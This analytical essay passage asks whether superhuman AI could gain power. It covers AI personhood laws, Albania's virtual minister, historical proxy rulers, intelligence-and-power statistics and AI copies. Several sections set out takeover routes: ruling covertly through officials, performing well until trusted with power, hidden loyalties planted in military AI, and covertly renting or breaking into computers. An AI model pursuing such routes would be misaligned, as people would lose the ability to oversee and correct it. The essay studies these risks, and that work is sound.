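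Patel uses Donald Trump as an example of accepted authority, tracing his power to a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. An AI could have all of Trump's skills without holding the presidency.

Grace adds that even a well-meaning AI would make a risky employee, because people don't understand AI systems well enough to know their values. This gives employers a reason to prefer a human with good software. An AI would also find it hard to save money as people do, because its owner receives what it earns. She imagines a world full of capable AIs that can't own property or vote, and that almost everyone regards with suspicion. Their main hope of gaining power there is to persuade people to hand it over, perhaps through moving claims that they are an oppressed minority.

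Weber distinguished traditional, charismatic and legal authority. An AI can't inherit traditional authority. It might attract some charismatic authority, judging by how attached some users already are to chatbots. Legal authority would require governments to create an office for it or recognise it as a person.

### Laws on AI personhood

A legal person can have rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and be sued, but they can't vote. Some scholars want a similar status for AI agents so that the law can give them incentives to behave well. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on American state laws, observes that this status might also let AI systems accumulate resources legally.

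Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. Legislators in other states have proposed similar bills. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it seems to have stalled. In September a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would also stop people using AI to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

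These laws arose mainly from concerns other than AI taking power. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces Washington state's bill, which lists AI beside the weather and astronomical objects, to a campaign that had won legal rights for a river. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies blaming their software for accidents. A later legislature can repeal such laws, so the article exaggerates when it says that their lack of an expiry date closes the question permanently.

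The sponsors of Tennessee's bill did have power in mind. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that named AI systems as chief executives and candidates who tried to run AI systems for office. The best-known candidate, Victor Miller, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. His own name was on the ballot, and he got about 3% of the vote.

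These laws may be easier to get around than they look. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that an American could set up a company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. The program would then control a legal person without being one. The scheme needs a human to start it, however, and courts might reject it. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre discuss "machine corporations" among the dangers of legal personhood for AI and want natural persons to keep control.

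Opposition to AI personhood extends beyond legislatures. On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. According to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), he also said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

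### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania appears to have given an AI high office. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an avatar in traditional dress, as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had started as an assistant on the government's public services website.

Diella has no ministerial powers in law. The German broadcaster DW reports that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella among the ministers, but made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and take responsibility. Channels TV reported that the opposition leader Sali Berisha asked who would control Diella, but the decree had already given Rama that responsibility.

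Rama was still defending the project a year later, in September 2026, when he told the United Nations General Assembly that its purpose was to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). By then Diella was the subject of lawsuits, and corruption investigations involved the people who built it, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania*. If Diella began choosing the winners of tenders, whoever controlled its instructions would have considerable power, and the public would find it harder to see who that was.

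### Promises about military decisions

Governments have been most careful, at least in public, about the use of force. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026; "SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI) found no such agreement in the written statements.

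Even a written promise to keep humans involved in targeting decisions would leave room for argument about what counts as involvement. An officer who studies a target for an hour takes part in the decision, and so does one who approves a computer's suggestion every thirty seconds. A court martial can hold either officer accountable, but the one who approves suggestions that quickly has left most of the judgement to the computer.

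### Ruling through somebody else

An AI without standing might still exercise power by acting through a person who has it. Regents, favourites and advisers have often governed in another's name.

Lucius Aelius Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, under Tiberius. He persuaded the emperor to station its scattered units in one camp beside the city. After Tiberius moved to the island of Capri in AD 27, Sejanus became the most powerful man in Rome, and senators competed to flatter him. In October 31 Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a letter. Macro told Sejanus that the letter would grant him new powers, so he came to hear it. While he listened, Macro promised the guards outside a bonus and sent them back to their camp. The letter was long and ambiguous. According to the Roman historian Cassius Dio, senators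 who had been applauding Sejanus moved away from him as its tone changed. Tiberius ordered his arrest only at the end of the letter, and Sejanus was dead by nightfall.

Johann Friedrich Struensee was a German doctor with no soldiers of his own who treated Christian VII of Denmark, an absolute monarch too mentally ill to govern. Struensee won the king's confidence, became the queen's lover, and by 1771 had the right to issue orders as valid as the king's own. He issued more than 1,000 of them, cutting court pensions and reorganising the administration, and in December he disbanded the royal foot guards. By then he had offended nobles, officials and soldiers, and almost nobody had a reason to defend him. Early on 17 January 1772, after a masked ball, a group around the king's stepmother woke the king and got him to sign orders for Struensee's arrest. Struensee was beheaded that April.

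Both men were capable, and both lost power when the person in whose name they acted gave that authority to somebody else. Struensee's case is the closer parallel to an AI, because he was an outsider whose only resource was his authority to sign for the king. But some advisers keep their power. Cardinal Richelieu ran France for Louis XIII for 18 years and died in office. In the Frankish kingdom, a family of chief ministers governed for weak kings for decades, until one of them, Pepin, took the crown in 751. His family had great estates and an army, but he still got the pope's approval first.

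An AI would have some advantages over Struensee. It would be easy to copy, so it could advise thousands of officials at once and would not depend on one man's signature. It also might not provoke the jealousy that a foreign doctor did. But each official would have power only while other people accepted their authority, and any official could stop taking the AI's advice. Miller's result in Cheyenne suggests that an open partnership with an AI would put voters off. A hidden one would avoid that problem until someone exposed it.

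### Delegating to a system that works

People may also openly give an AI power because it does the job better, without thinking it has any right to rule. Grace concedes that AI systems might perform well enough to make up for the distrust. In Hume's terms, this would be an opinion of interest.

Suppose an AI evaluates a ministry's tenders for ten years and makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. The ministry then dismisses the staff. The minister can still formally overrule the AI, but nobody left at the ministry can tell when she should. Hume described a similar shift of power, citing the House of Commons as an example. He thought that a propertied class with no share in government would find it hard to claim one, but could gradually extend its authority if the constitution gave it even a small share.

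A good record offers limited reassurance, because a system that wanted more power would have reason to do well until it had it. Stalin was an efficient organiser, and his colleagues gave him the Secretariat for that reason. People can, however, delegate narrowly. A ministry could keep a few evaluators to recheck a random sample of tenders, which would cost much less than doing all the work by hand. But ministries might stop paying for this after years without a problem.

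### Replacing the people who obey

Arendt allowed one exception to her claim that every regime needs willing helpers. She thought robot soldiers might let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pressing a button. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, centres on the same possibility. It argues that people who tried to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers.

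"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could commission military AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties, which might be very hard to detect, into systems that the government later buys. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or find weaknesses in an opponent's computers.

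Secrecy alone gives a small group a large advantage. Suppose everyone who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With 500 participants, the chance that it stays secret is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. With 20, it is about 82%. Another problem for the Soviet plotters of 1991 was that they didn't know whether their troops would fire. Machines that obeyed whoever held the right password would have removed that uncertainty.

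Automated labour would also matter after the coup. Olson's stationary bandit left the villagers most of their grain because he wanted them to plant again. A ruler whose machines did the farming would have less reason to leave them anything, and a general strike would give them no leverage over him.

This is the strongest reply because it alone could make consent unnecessary. It depends on governments automating most of their forces and designing the automated systems badly. Davidson and colleagues recommend that military systems refuse illegal orders, that several people share control over them, and that outside experts test them for hidden loyalties. Human soldiers and foreign armies would also keep their weapons during the change.

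An AI needs human sponsors on all three routes, but for different lengths of time. An AI that rules through a minister needs the minister for as long as it rules that way. One that gains power by doing a job well needs people to keep giving it work until they can no longer manage without it. Automated force needs people to pay for the machines, build them and put them into service, but after that it might need nobody. In most of the cases Davidson and colleagues consider, the sponsor takes power and uses the AI to do it. For the AI itself to rule, the machines would have to obey it instead of the sponsor. He would then be vulnerable in the way Roman emperors were, several of whom were killed by their own guards.

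## Whether the human range of intelligence is too narrow to compare

Sejanus, Struensee and everyone else in the historical record competed with other humans. People who worry about AI often reply that this makes the record nearly irrelevant. In their view, human minds are so alike that money, luck and allies decide contests between people, whereas a gap in intelligence as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees would decide everything.

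Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made this argument with a drawing in *My Childhood Role Model*. Most people picture a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky drew a longer line, with a mouse and a chimpanzee on the left, the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side just beyond them, and a lot of empty space to the right. When he showed it at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be much further to the right.

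Yudkowsky gave a genetic reason for thinking the human range is narrow in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that if brains mattered most, people with extremely high IQs would take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that no human brain contains much machinery that the others lack. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genetic parts, and half the population has each part. Only about one person in 1,000 (1 in 2¹⁰) inherits all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex machinery therefore has to be almost universal in a species. On this view, Einstein's brain had the same machinery as other people's, but slightly better tuned.

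Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out how easily a modern army would beat one from the 1800s, according to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* The reviewer prefers the example of a five-year-old who plans to trap her parents in their room and eat ice cream, but doesn't know enough about adults to see why the plan will fail. Both comparisons mix ability with resources. The modern army wins with weapons that other people invented and built, and the parents are bigger, control the food and have the law on their side.

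### Range restriction

If all the cars in a race are the same model, the drivers largely decide who wins, and engine power hardly correlates with the results. If a few much more powerful cars join, the correlation rises, even though each extra unit of horsepower helps as much as before. The weakening of a correlation when the range is narrow is called range restriction, and it is why Strenze left studies of gifted children out of his analysis of intelligence and success.

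The model of power and intelligence with a correlation of r = 0.3 can show how large the effect might be. In that model, a person's power is r times their intelligence, plus a contribution from everything else. Both are in human SDs, and the contribution from everything else has an SD of √(1 − r²). Now imagine a mixed population of people and machines whose intelligence is u times as spread out. If the slope and the scatter around it stay the same, the part of power that comes from intelligence has an SD of ru, and power as a whole has an SD of √(r²u² + 1 − r²). Dividing the first by the second gives the new correlation:

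ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With r = 0.3 and u = 5, this is 1.5/√3.16, or about 0.84.

| Spread of intelligence compared with humans (u) | Correlation with power | Share of variation in power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 91% |

So the modest correlations found among people are compatible with intelligence determining nearly everything in a more varied population. That answers the objection about Einstein, but it doesn't establish that intelligence would do so, because the calculation assumes that the slope stays at 0.3 far beyond anyone ever tested, and the two sides disagree about the slope.

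In the same model, the most powerful person alive is about 6.3 SDs above average in power. At a slope of 0.3, an AI's intelligence would need to be 21 SDs above the human average for its expected power to reach that level. That figure changes a lot if the slope changes above an IQ of 160, which is four SDs above average.

| Slope above an IQ of 160 | Expected power of an AI 21 SDs above average | Intelligence needed to match the most powerful person |
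|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 SDs | No amount is enough |
| 0.1 | 2.9 SDs | 55 SDs above average |
| 0.3 | 6.3 SDs | 21 SDs |
| 0.6 | 11.4 SDs | 12.5 SDs |

There is little evidence for choosing one row over another. In Finland, earnings rise faster with test scores near the top of the range, but the test doesn't distinguish between people with IQs above about 126.

Keeping the scatter fixed is also a substantial assumption, because it treats the AI's money, allies and legal standing as if they came from the same distribution as people's. If its lack of legal standing lowers its power by three SDs, then at a slope of 0.3 it needs another ten SDs of intelligence to make up the difference.

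The figure of 0.3 also comes largely from studies of test scores, and Yudkowsky and Soares mean something broader by intelligence. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, they accept that nerds don't run the world. They use the word for everything that separates human brains from mouse brains, including charisma, which also comes from the brain. That definition is coherent, and the slope for this broader ability may well be steeper than 0.3, but nobody has measured that slope. Under this definition, an AI's scores in mathematics are only partial evidence of how intelligent it is.

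A participant in an online discussion, *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, raises a related difficulty. A single number works fairly well for people because their abilities correlate and their range is restricted, but it may work badly for machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from 2026, notes that on a linear scale narrow AI ranks below people even when it beats them at some tasks, because people can do many more. An AI might be 21 SDs above average at proving theorems and two at getting a committee to agree, and the formula can't represent this mixture.

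### Hawking's cat

Cegłowski, a web developer, doubts that even an enormous gap in intelligence gives control. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into its carrier. Hawking was paralysed, so his intelligence would not have helped if the cat refused. Cegłowski thinks the comparison is fair because a new AI would have no body either. Einstein could have picked the cat up, but only by using his muscles. Cegłowski also mentions the Australian soldiers who lost to emus in the 1930s despite having machine guns.

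MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* argues that an internet connection is a good substitute for a body. An AI could trade shares, rent computers and pay somebody to catch the cat. People are also easier to influence than cats, because they understand language and act on arguments, offers and threats. MIRI says that repeated contests, such as the one with the emus, favour the side that learns. People once fought rats with clubs and now use poison and birth control. This fits quite well with events in Australia, where the soldiers gave up in 1932, but two years later the government paid bounties on about 57,000 emus in six months.

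However, paying somebody to catch a cat takes resources such as money and an account. Hawking had both, and his nurses would probably have put the cat in the carrier if he had asked. His example therefore supports a narrower claim than Cegłowski intended, that intelligence is nearly useless to someone with no resources at all. MIRI's reply makes it plausible that an AI could start with few resources, provided people will work for a client they never meet. It doesn't show that an AI that can hire people for small tasks could go on to command an army.

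### How wide the human range is

Katja Grace denies that people are close together in ability. In chess, a gap of D points in Elo rating means odds of 10^(D/400) to one in favor of the stronger player, counting a draw as half a win. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points, or odds of 100,000 to one. The gap between amateur play and random moves might be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points, though she takes those figures from guesses on a chess forum.

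In chess ratings, the range from a beginner to the best human is more than twice as wide as the gap between the best human and the best engines. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives a beginner's rating as about 1,000, the highest human rating ever as Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and the best engines' ratings as above 3,600. At these ratings, the odds are about 50,000 to one for Carlsen against the beginner, and about 60 to one for an engine against Carlsen.

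AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds the example of a Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. It also responds to the argument that people with similar brains must have similar abilities. Runners' bodies are nearly identical in design, yet the fastest people sprint 100 metres in about half the time of mediocre runners. Harmful mutations keep appearing in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not brains were easy to improve. AI Impacts concludes that we can't infer much from human variation about how hard it is to go further.

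One reply to these examples is that they mix general ability with training. A commenter on one of Grace's articles compares the gap between a novice and a champion to the difference that extra training on British history makes to a language model. Such training can greatly improve performance even if general ability hardly changes. This is a fair criticism of the chess figures, as Carlsen has practised since childhood. But it doesn't help much with power, because the people who gain power have practised too. Cortés had years of experience in the Caribbean, and Stalin had spent two decades in the party.

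Proponents can also accept that the human range is wide. Carlsen's odds of 60 to one are still terrible, even if a beginner's are much worse. But both players in chess start with the same pieces, so ratings don't show how much skill makes up for missing resources. Handicap games do show this. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo, a much stronger player, 5–1 when it started every game without one of its knights. Engines later designed for such handicaps have beaten grandmasters in fast games.

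### Brains or accumulated culture

The comparison with chimpanzees is the strongest support for a steep slope, because people dominate chimpanzees completely. In *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, also in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chimpanzees don't write at all, not even bad scientific papers. They infer that our ancestors crossed some threshold beyond which civilisation became possible, since human and chimpanzee brains are biologically similar.

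But this is a single case. The essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* considers others and doesn't find the same pattern. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards, but they don't rule leopards, which sometimes kill chimpanzees. If power rose steadily with intelligence across species, chimpanzees would have some of the control over leopards that humans have over both.

Another explanation is that people accumulate knowledge. In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that nobody is intelligent enough to work out alone how to live in even one difficult habitat. The explorer John Franklin took two well-equipped ships to the Canadian Arctic in 1845, and the ice trapped them off King William Island. His men had the same kind of brains as the Netsilik people, who had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and they had about two years to work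 out how to survive there, but they all died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived.

A community can also lose knowledge while its members' brains stay the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks and bows but couldn't make them. They lived without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make them.

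Joseph Henrich thinks evolution shaped people specifically for learning from each other. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, chimpanzees and orangutans do almost as well as toddlers on tests of spatial reasoning, tool use, causality and quantity. People are furthest ahead in social learning. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports Henrich's view that larger and better-connected populations accumulate know-how faster.

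David Chapman goes further in a passage from his book *Better without AI*, which a commenter quotes below the chimpanzee essay. He says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. That is an overstatement, because human foragers had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000, while chimpanzees never left the forests and savannahs of Africa. But if our species is 200,000 years old and farming about 12,000, people with brains much like ours spent 94% of that time without farms. The difference in power between those foragers and a modern state can't be due to much better brains.

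If this account is right, the chimpanzee comparison suggests that power depends more on crossing a threshold than on gradual gains in intelligence. Species that can accumulate a lot of knowledge eventually become very powerful, while other animals stay weak. An AI would be past this threshold, as we are, and it's unclear whether there is another one above us.

Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat more capable than a person to match the work of a society. Someone twice as intelligent as anyone else could afford more technology, but it wouldn't be twice as good, because each person adds almost nothing to the technology people share. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

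Yudkowsky answers with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind built in 2017. People had developed the game over thousands of years and recorded their best play. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules, played against itself and surpassed all of that knowledge in three days. Yudkowsky sees no sharp difference between learning Go this way and learning to reason or do science, since human civilisation also taught itself. He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who had agreed on their moves online, as evidence that adding more people doesn't always add much ability.

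These examples show that accumulated human knowledge isn't always necessary. But the rules of Go fit on a page, and a computer can play millions of games and score each one exactly. Nobody can simulate a coup or a coalition government that way. A better answer is that an AI can learn human culture by reading instead of rebuilding it. Franklin's men had a large library that evidently lacked the books they needed, whereas a language model has absorbed much of what people have written about Arctic survival and other subjects. Grace guesses that AI systems will extract more from this written knowledge than people do, and that her objection may therefore make little difference. She adds that people learn some things by living and working with others, and that AI systems might not have the same access to these.

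Humans also never depended on chimpanzees' labour. They could take the forests without chimpanzees' cooperation, so their power over chimpanzees isn't power in the sense of getting others to do things. An AI that depended on human labour, for example to run power stations, would be in a different position, however large the gap in intelligence.

### Limits to improvement

A high slope is also impossible if there is little left to gain. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful child already plays it perfectly. Forks have very little, because a genius could improve one only slightly. Other tasks have little headroom because they are too unpredictable. Weather forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they go, and an AI probably couldn't extend them by much.

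Yudkowsky replies that a limit can be real and still be too high to protect anyone. A supernova isn't infinitely hot, he points out, but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit. To win a contest, an AI only has to be better than its opponent, not nearly perfect. Grace accepts that competitive tasks probably leave machines room to beat people, but she notes that the gains may cancel out if both sides have AI, as when superb prosecutors face superb defence lawyers.

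Which of them is right probably depends on the route to power. AI may have a lot of room to surpass humans at breaking into computers. It seems to have less room in persuasion, at least in short conversations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' tests of political chatbots, models trained with far more computing power were only slightly more persuasive. Seizing power also depends on events that neither side can predict well, such as a general falling ill or a rumour spreading.

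### From beginner to champion

Yudkowsky's drawing suggests that AI should move quickly from village idiot to Einstein. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, checked this against the history of chess. Programs took about four decades to get from weak amateur play to beating the world champion. Go took about 25 years, although the last gains came abruptly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) observes that Go programs went in six months from never having won a professional game to beating one of the world's best players.

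Part of the delay in chess came from the methods programmers used. Grace estimates that doubling a computer's speed added only 30 to 60 Elo points. At 60 points a doubling, a program needs 25 doublings to climb from 1,300 to 2,800, which takes nearly 40 years if speed doubles every 18 months. She guesses, from the loose relation between brain size and intelligence in people, that doubling a brain's size would add about 300 points. A machine that improved at that rate would need five doublings, or seven and a half years.

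AI has improved much faster at mathematics than it did at chess. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

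OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems, but this doesn't seem to have given GPT-5.4 Pro an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones OpenAI hadn't seen.

It isn't quite fair to compare fourteen months for mathematics with forty years for chess. The chess figure starts with weak amateurs, while most people couldn't solve a single Tier 4 problem, so the mathematics figure covers only the top of the human range and perhaps some of what lies above it. In 2021 the best language models still got almost half of a standard set of primary-school word problems wrong. From that point, AI took about five years to cross the human range in mathematics. Five years is much closer to Yudkowsky's drawing than the forty years for chess, although he drew people almost as a single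 point.

This progress is strong evidence for the first premise of the worry about AI, that machines may far exceed people in intelligence. It is also evidence that they can go from mediocre to superhuman faster than many legislatures pass a law. We can infer little about the slope from it. GPT-6 Astra surpassed most mathematicians without gaining an office, a bank account or anyone's obedience, and people who wanted its help with a proof could simply use it. This isn't strong evidence that the slope is low, though, because mathematicians seldom get power by proving theorems, and OpenAI still controls the model.

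Skill at gaining power also may not improve as fast as skill at mathematics. A computer can check many mathematical answers in seconds, so developers can train a model on an enormous number of attempts. Someone who plans to win over a general finds out whether the plan works only by trying it, and may not get a second attempt.

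## How an AI differs from an ambitious person

Someone trying to win over a general can also be in only one place at a time. In 1813 the allies planned to avoid Napoleon and attack his marshals, and this worked because there was only one of him. The plan would have been useless if a copy of him had commanded every French army.

Everyone in the historical record shared this limit and at least four others.

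| Limit | A person it hurt | Does an AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| One body | Napoleon in 1813 | No, but it needs computer chips |
| One stream of attention | Zinoviev, who skipped the meetings on party staffing | Each copy does, but there can be many copies |
| Slow learning | Trotsky, who joined the Bolsheviks late and misjudged his colleagues | Partly |
| Subordinates with their own aims | Napoleon in 1814, when his marshals refused to march | Unclear |
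| Illness and death | Lenin, after his strokes | No, but its owner can switch it off |

In training, a model absorbs more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, and every copy starts with the results. Models have more trouble learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a July test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and showed little sign of learning from experience, though this is only one game. Cortés and Stalin acquired much of their skill by trying things and watching how people reacted, so an AI that can't do this has a serious handicap.

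Whether copies of an AI are disloyal depends on what they want. Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, argues that a company staffed by copies would have no principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting employees to pursue their employer's aims instead of their own. This is plausible if every copy wants the same thing for the world, such as a higher profit for the firm. But if each copy wants to keep itself running, two of them may compete for the same chip. Copies of one model already work against each other when a buyer and a seller both use it to bargain.

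### A thousand subordinates or a thousand copies

A leader who divides a 50-hour week equally among 1,000 subordinates can give each of them three minutes. She can do better by appointing ten deputies, who each supervise ten managers, who each supervise ten staff. Each deputy then gets five hours of her week, but her wishes pass through three conversations before they reach the staff. If each conversation conveys 90% of her wishes correctly, about 73% arrive intact (0.9³). She also has to pay the 110 deputies and managers, some of whom may want her job.

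If an AI filled the 1,000 posts with copies of itself, each copy could work all 168 hours of the week, so each post would get 10,080 minutes of the leader's own judgement instead of three. The leader's aims would be built into every copy, so nobody would have to explain them. One system could therefore staff a whole organisation, including the middle ranks that Stalin spent years filling. It could also keep secrets better, because a plot that needs hundreds of people usually leaks.

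Copies of an AI do not automatically know what the others have learned since they were copied. If a thousand copies each write a 500-word report on their week, the reports total 500,000 words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 33 hours to read them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (which makes the AI model Claude), describes future systems that would run as millions of copies and work at 10 to 100 times human speed. At ten times human speed, the reading would take a little over three hours.

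Patel expects the copies to share memory more directly. A central system would send out specialised copies and reabsorb what they learned, through summaries or by editing the numbers that make up the model. If that works, a lesson that one copy learns from an angry customer would reach every other copy at once. People pass on such lessons by teaching, which takes years.

Thinking faster helps less when other people have to act. Suppose a treaty takes 30 days to negotiate, and a leader spends 3 days thinking and 27 waiting for other governments. Thinking 100 times as fast shortens the negotiation to just over 27 days. Amodei accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit fast systems.

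### Shared mistakes and borrowed hardware

A staff made up of copies of one AI has a weakness that a human staff does not. Suppose three inspectors check every invoice, and each misses 5% of forgeries. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss about one forgery in 8,000 (0.05³). If the inspectors are identical and see the same invoice, they all miss the same forgeries, so together they still miss one in 20.

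Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because a model's answers are partly random and each copy has seen different documents. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference is a poor choice for checking its copies' work.

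An opponent who finds a weakness in one copy of an AI model can exploit it in the other copies. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions that Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. The same tactic would probably have emptied most of 1,000 machines run by that model, whereas many of 1,000 human shopkeepers would have refused.

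A conqueror could feed new recruits with captured grain, but each new copy of an AI needs hardware that somebody owns, and the owner can charge more for it or cut the power. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for everybody at once, even though some users were attached to it. An AI might secretly rent computers or break into them, but the more copies it ran, the harder they would be to hide.

### Does intelligence pay groups better?

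If one AI system can fill every post in an organisation, it may be better to compare it with a company or a country than with Einstein or Stalin. That would matter a great deal if intelligence benefits groups more than individuals, as the economist Garett Jones believes.

Jones (2011), in *National IQ and National Productivity*, reports that 15 extra IQ points go with about 15% higher wages within a country and about 150% higher productivity between countries. He offers several explanations for the difference. People with high scores tend to save more, which pays for machinery that their neighbours also use. They also cooperate more in experiments where players meet repeatedly, and they are more likely to support policies that favour markets.

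His other explanation concerns products that a single mistake can ruin. Suppose a computer chip takes 100 steps to make. If workers get each step right 99.9% of the time, about 90% of the chips work, but at 99% only 37% do. This drop in accuracy would hardly affect one worker's pay, but it cuts the factory's output of working chips by more than half.

But the national IQ figures are very weak. Jones took them from a database that the psychologist Richard Lynn compiled with co-authors. LSE (2023) points out that nobody published a method for choosing the samples, and that the African samples Lynn included showed lower ability than the ones he left out. Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* profiles Rebecca Sear, a psychologist who wants journals to retract every paper based on the database. She says the samples for some countries contain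 too many children or rural people. Journals have so far retracted two of the papers she complained about.

In *Hive Mind*, Jones finds a similar pattern using international school tests instead of Lynn's samples, but this doesn't settle what causes it. Countries scoring in the bottom tenth are about one-eighth as rich as those in the top tenth. The economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko also found that test scores predict far more for nations than for individuals, but they thought the national comparison overstated how much the scores cause growth. Jones's 2011 paper cites evidence that lead, arsenic and poor nutrition lower children's scores. Poor countries have more of all three, so part of the link must come from poverty lowering scores.

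Two other objections concern the contrast between individuals and nations. Kling suggests in *Great Minds and Hive Minds* that the national correlation may be high because averaging over many people removes noise. That would raise the correlation but should hardly change the slope, and the contrast between 15% and 150% is a difference in slope. A more damaging objection, from a post on the economics site Econlib, is that if norms of equality hold down the pay of the most able workers, their wages understate what they produce, and part of the contrast disappears.

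So the 150% figure is no basis for a forecast about AI, but the idea behind it doesn't depend on national IQ scores. Richard Trevithick died poor while other people grew rich from steam engines. An organisation made up of copies of an AI with a common aim would keep the benefits of each copy's discoveries. The modest correlations between intelligence and success among individuals could therefore understate how much intelligence would help such a group.

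### Firms without people

Patel applies this reasoning to business. He expects to see automated firms outcompeting everyone else "in normal capitalist ways" "rather than a single AI outthinking everyone else".

In his account, a firm would copy its best engineers, and then whole teams that had worked well together. Copies of an AI chief executive would replace all of Google's 30,000 or so middle managers. When a branch of the business succeeded, the firm could duplicate it in another industry. The essayist Gwern Branwen observes that human companies can't do this because they consist of people, and a new office never quite reproduces the old one.

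Such firms might become enormous. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because organising work internally is often cheaper than arranging each task on the market, so cheaper internal communication should make them larger. But Patel doubts that one firm would inevitably absorb the economy. A planner needs some outside measure of whether its plans are working. Profits and losses supply that measure, but a giant firm with few competitors could still lose track of whether its plans work. He is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how these firms would work.

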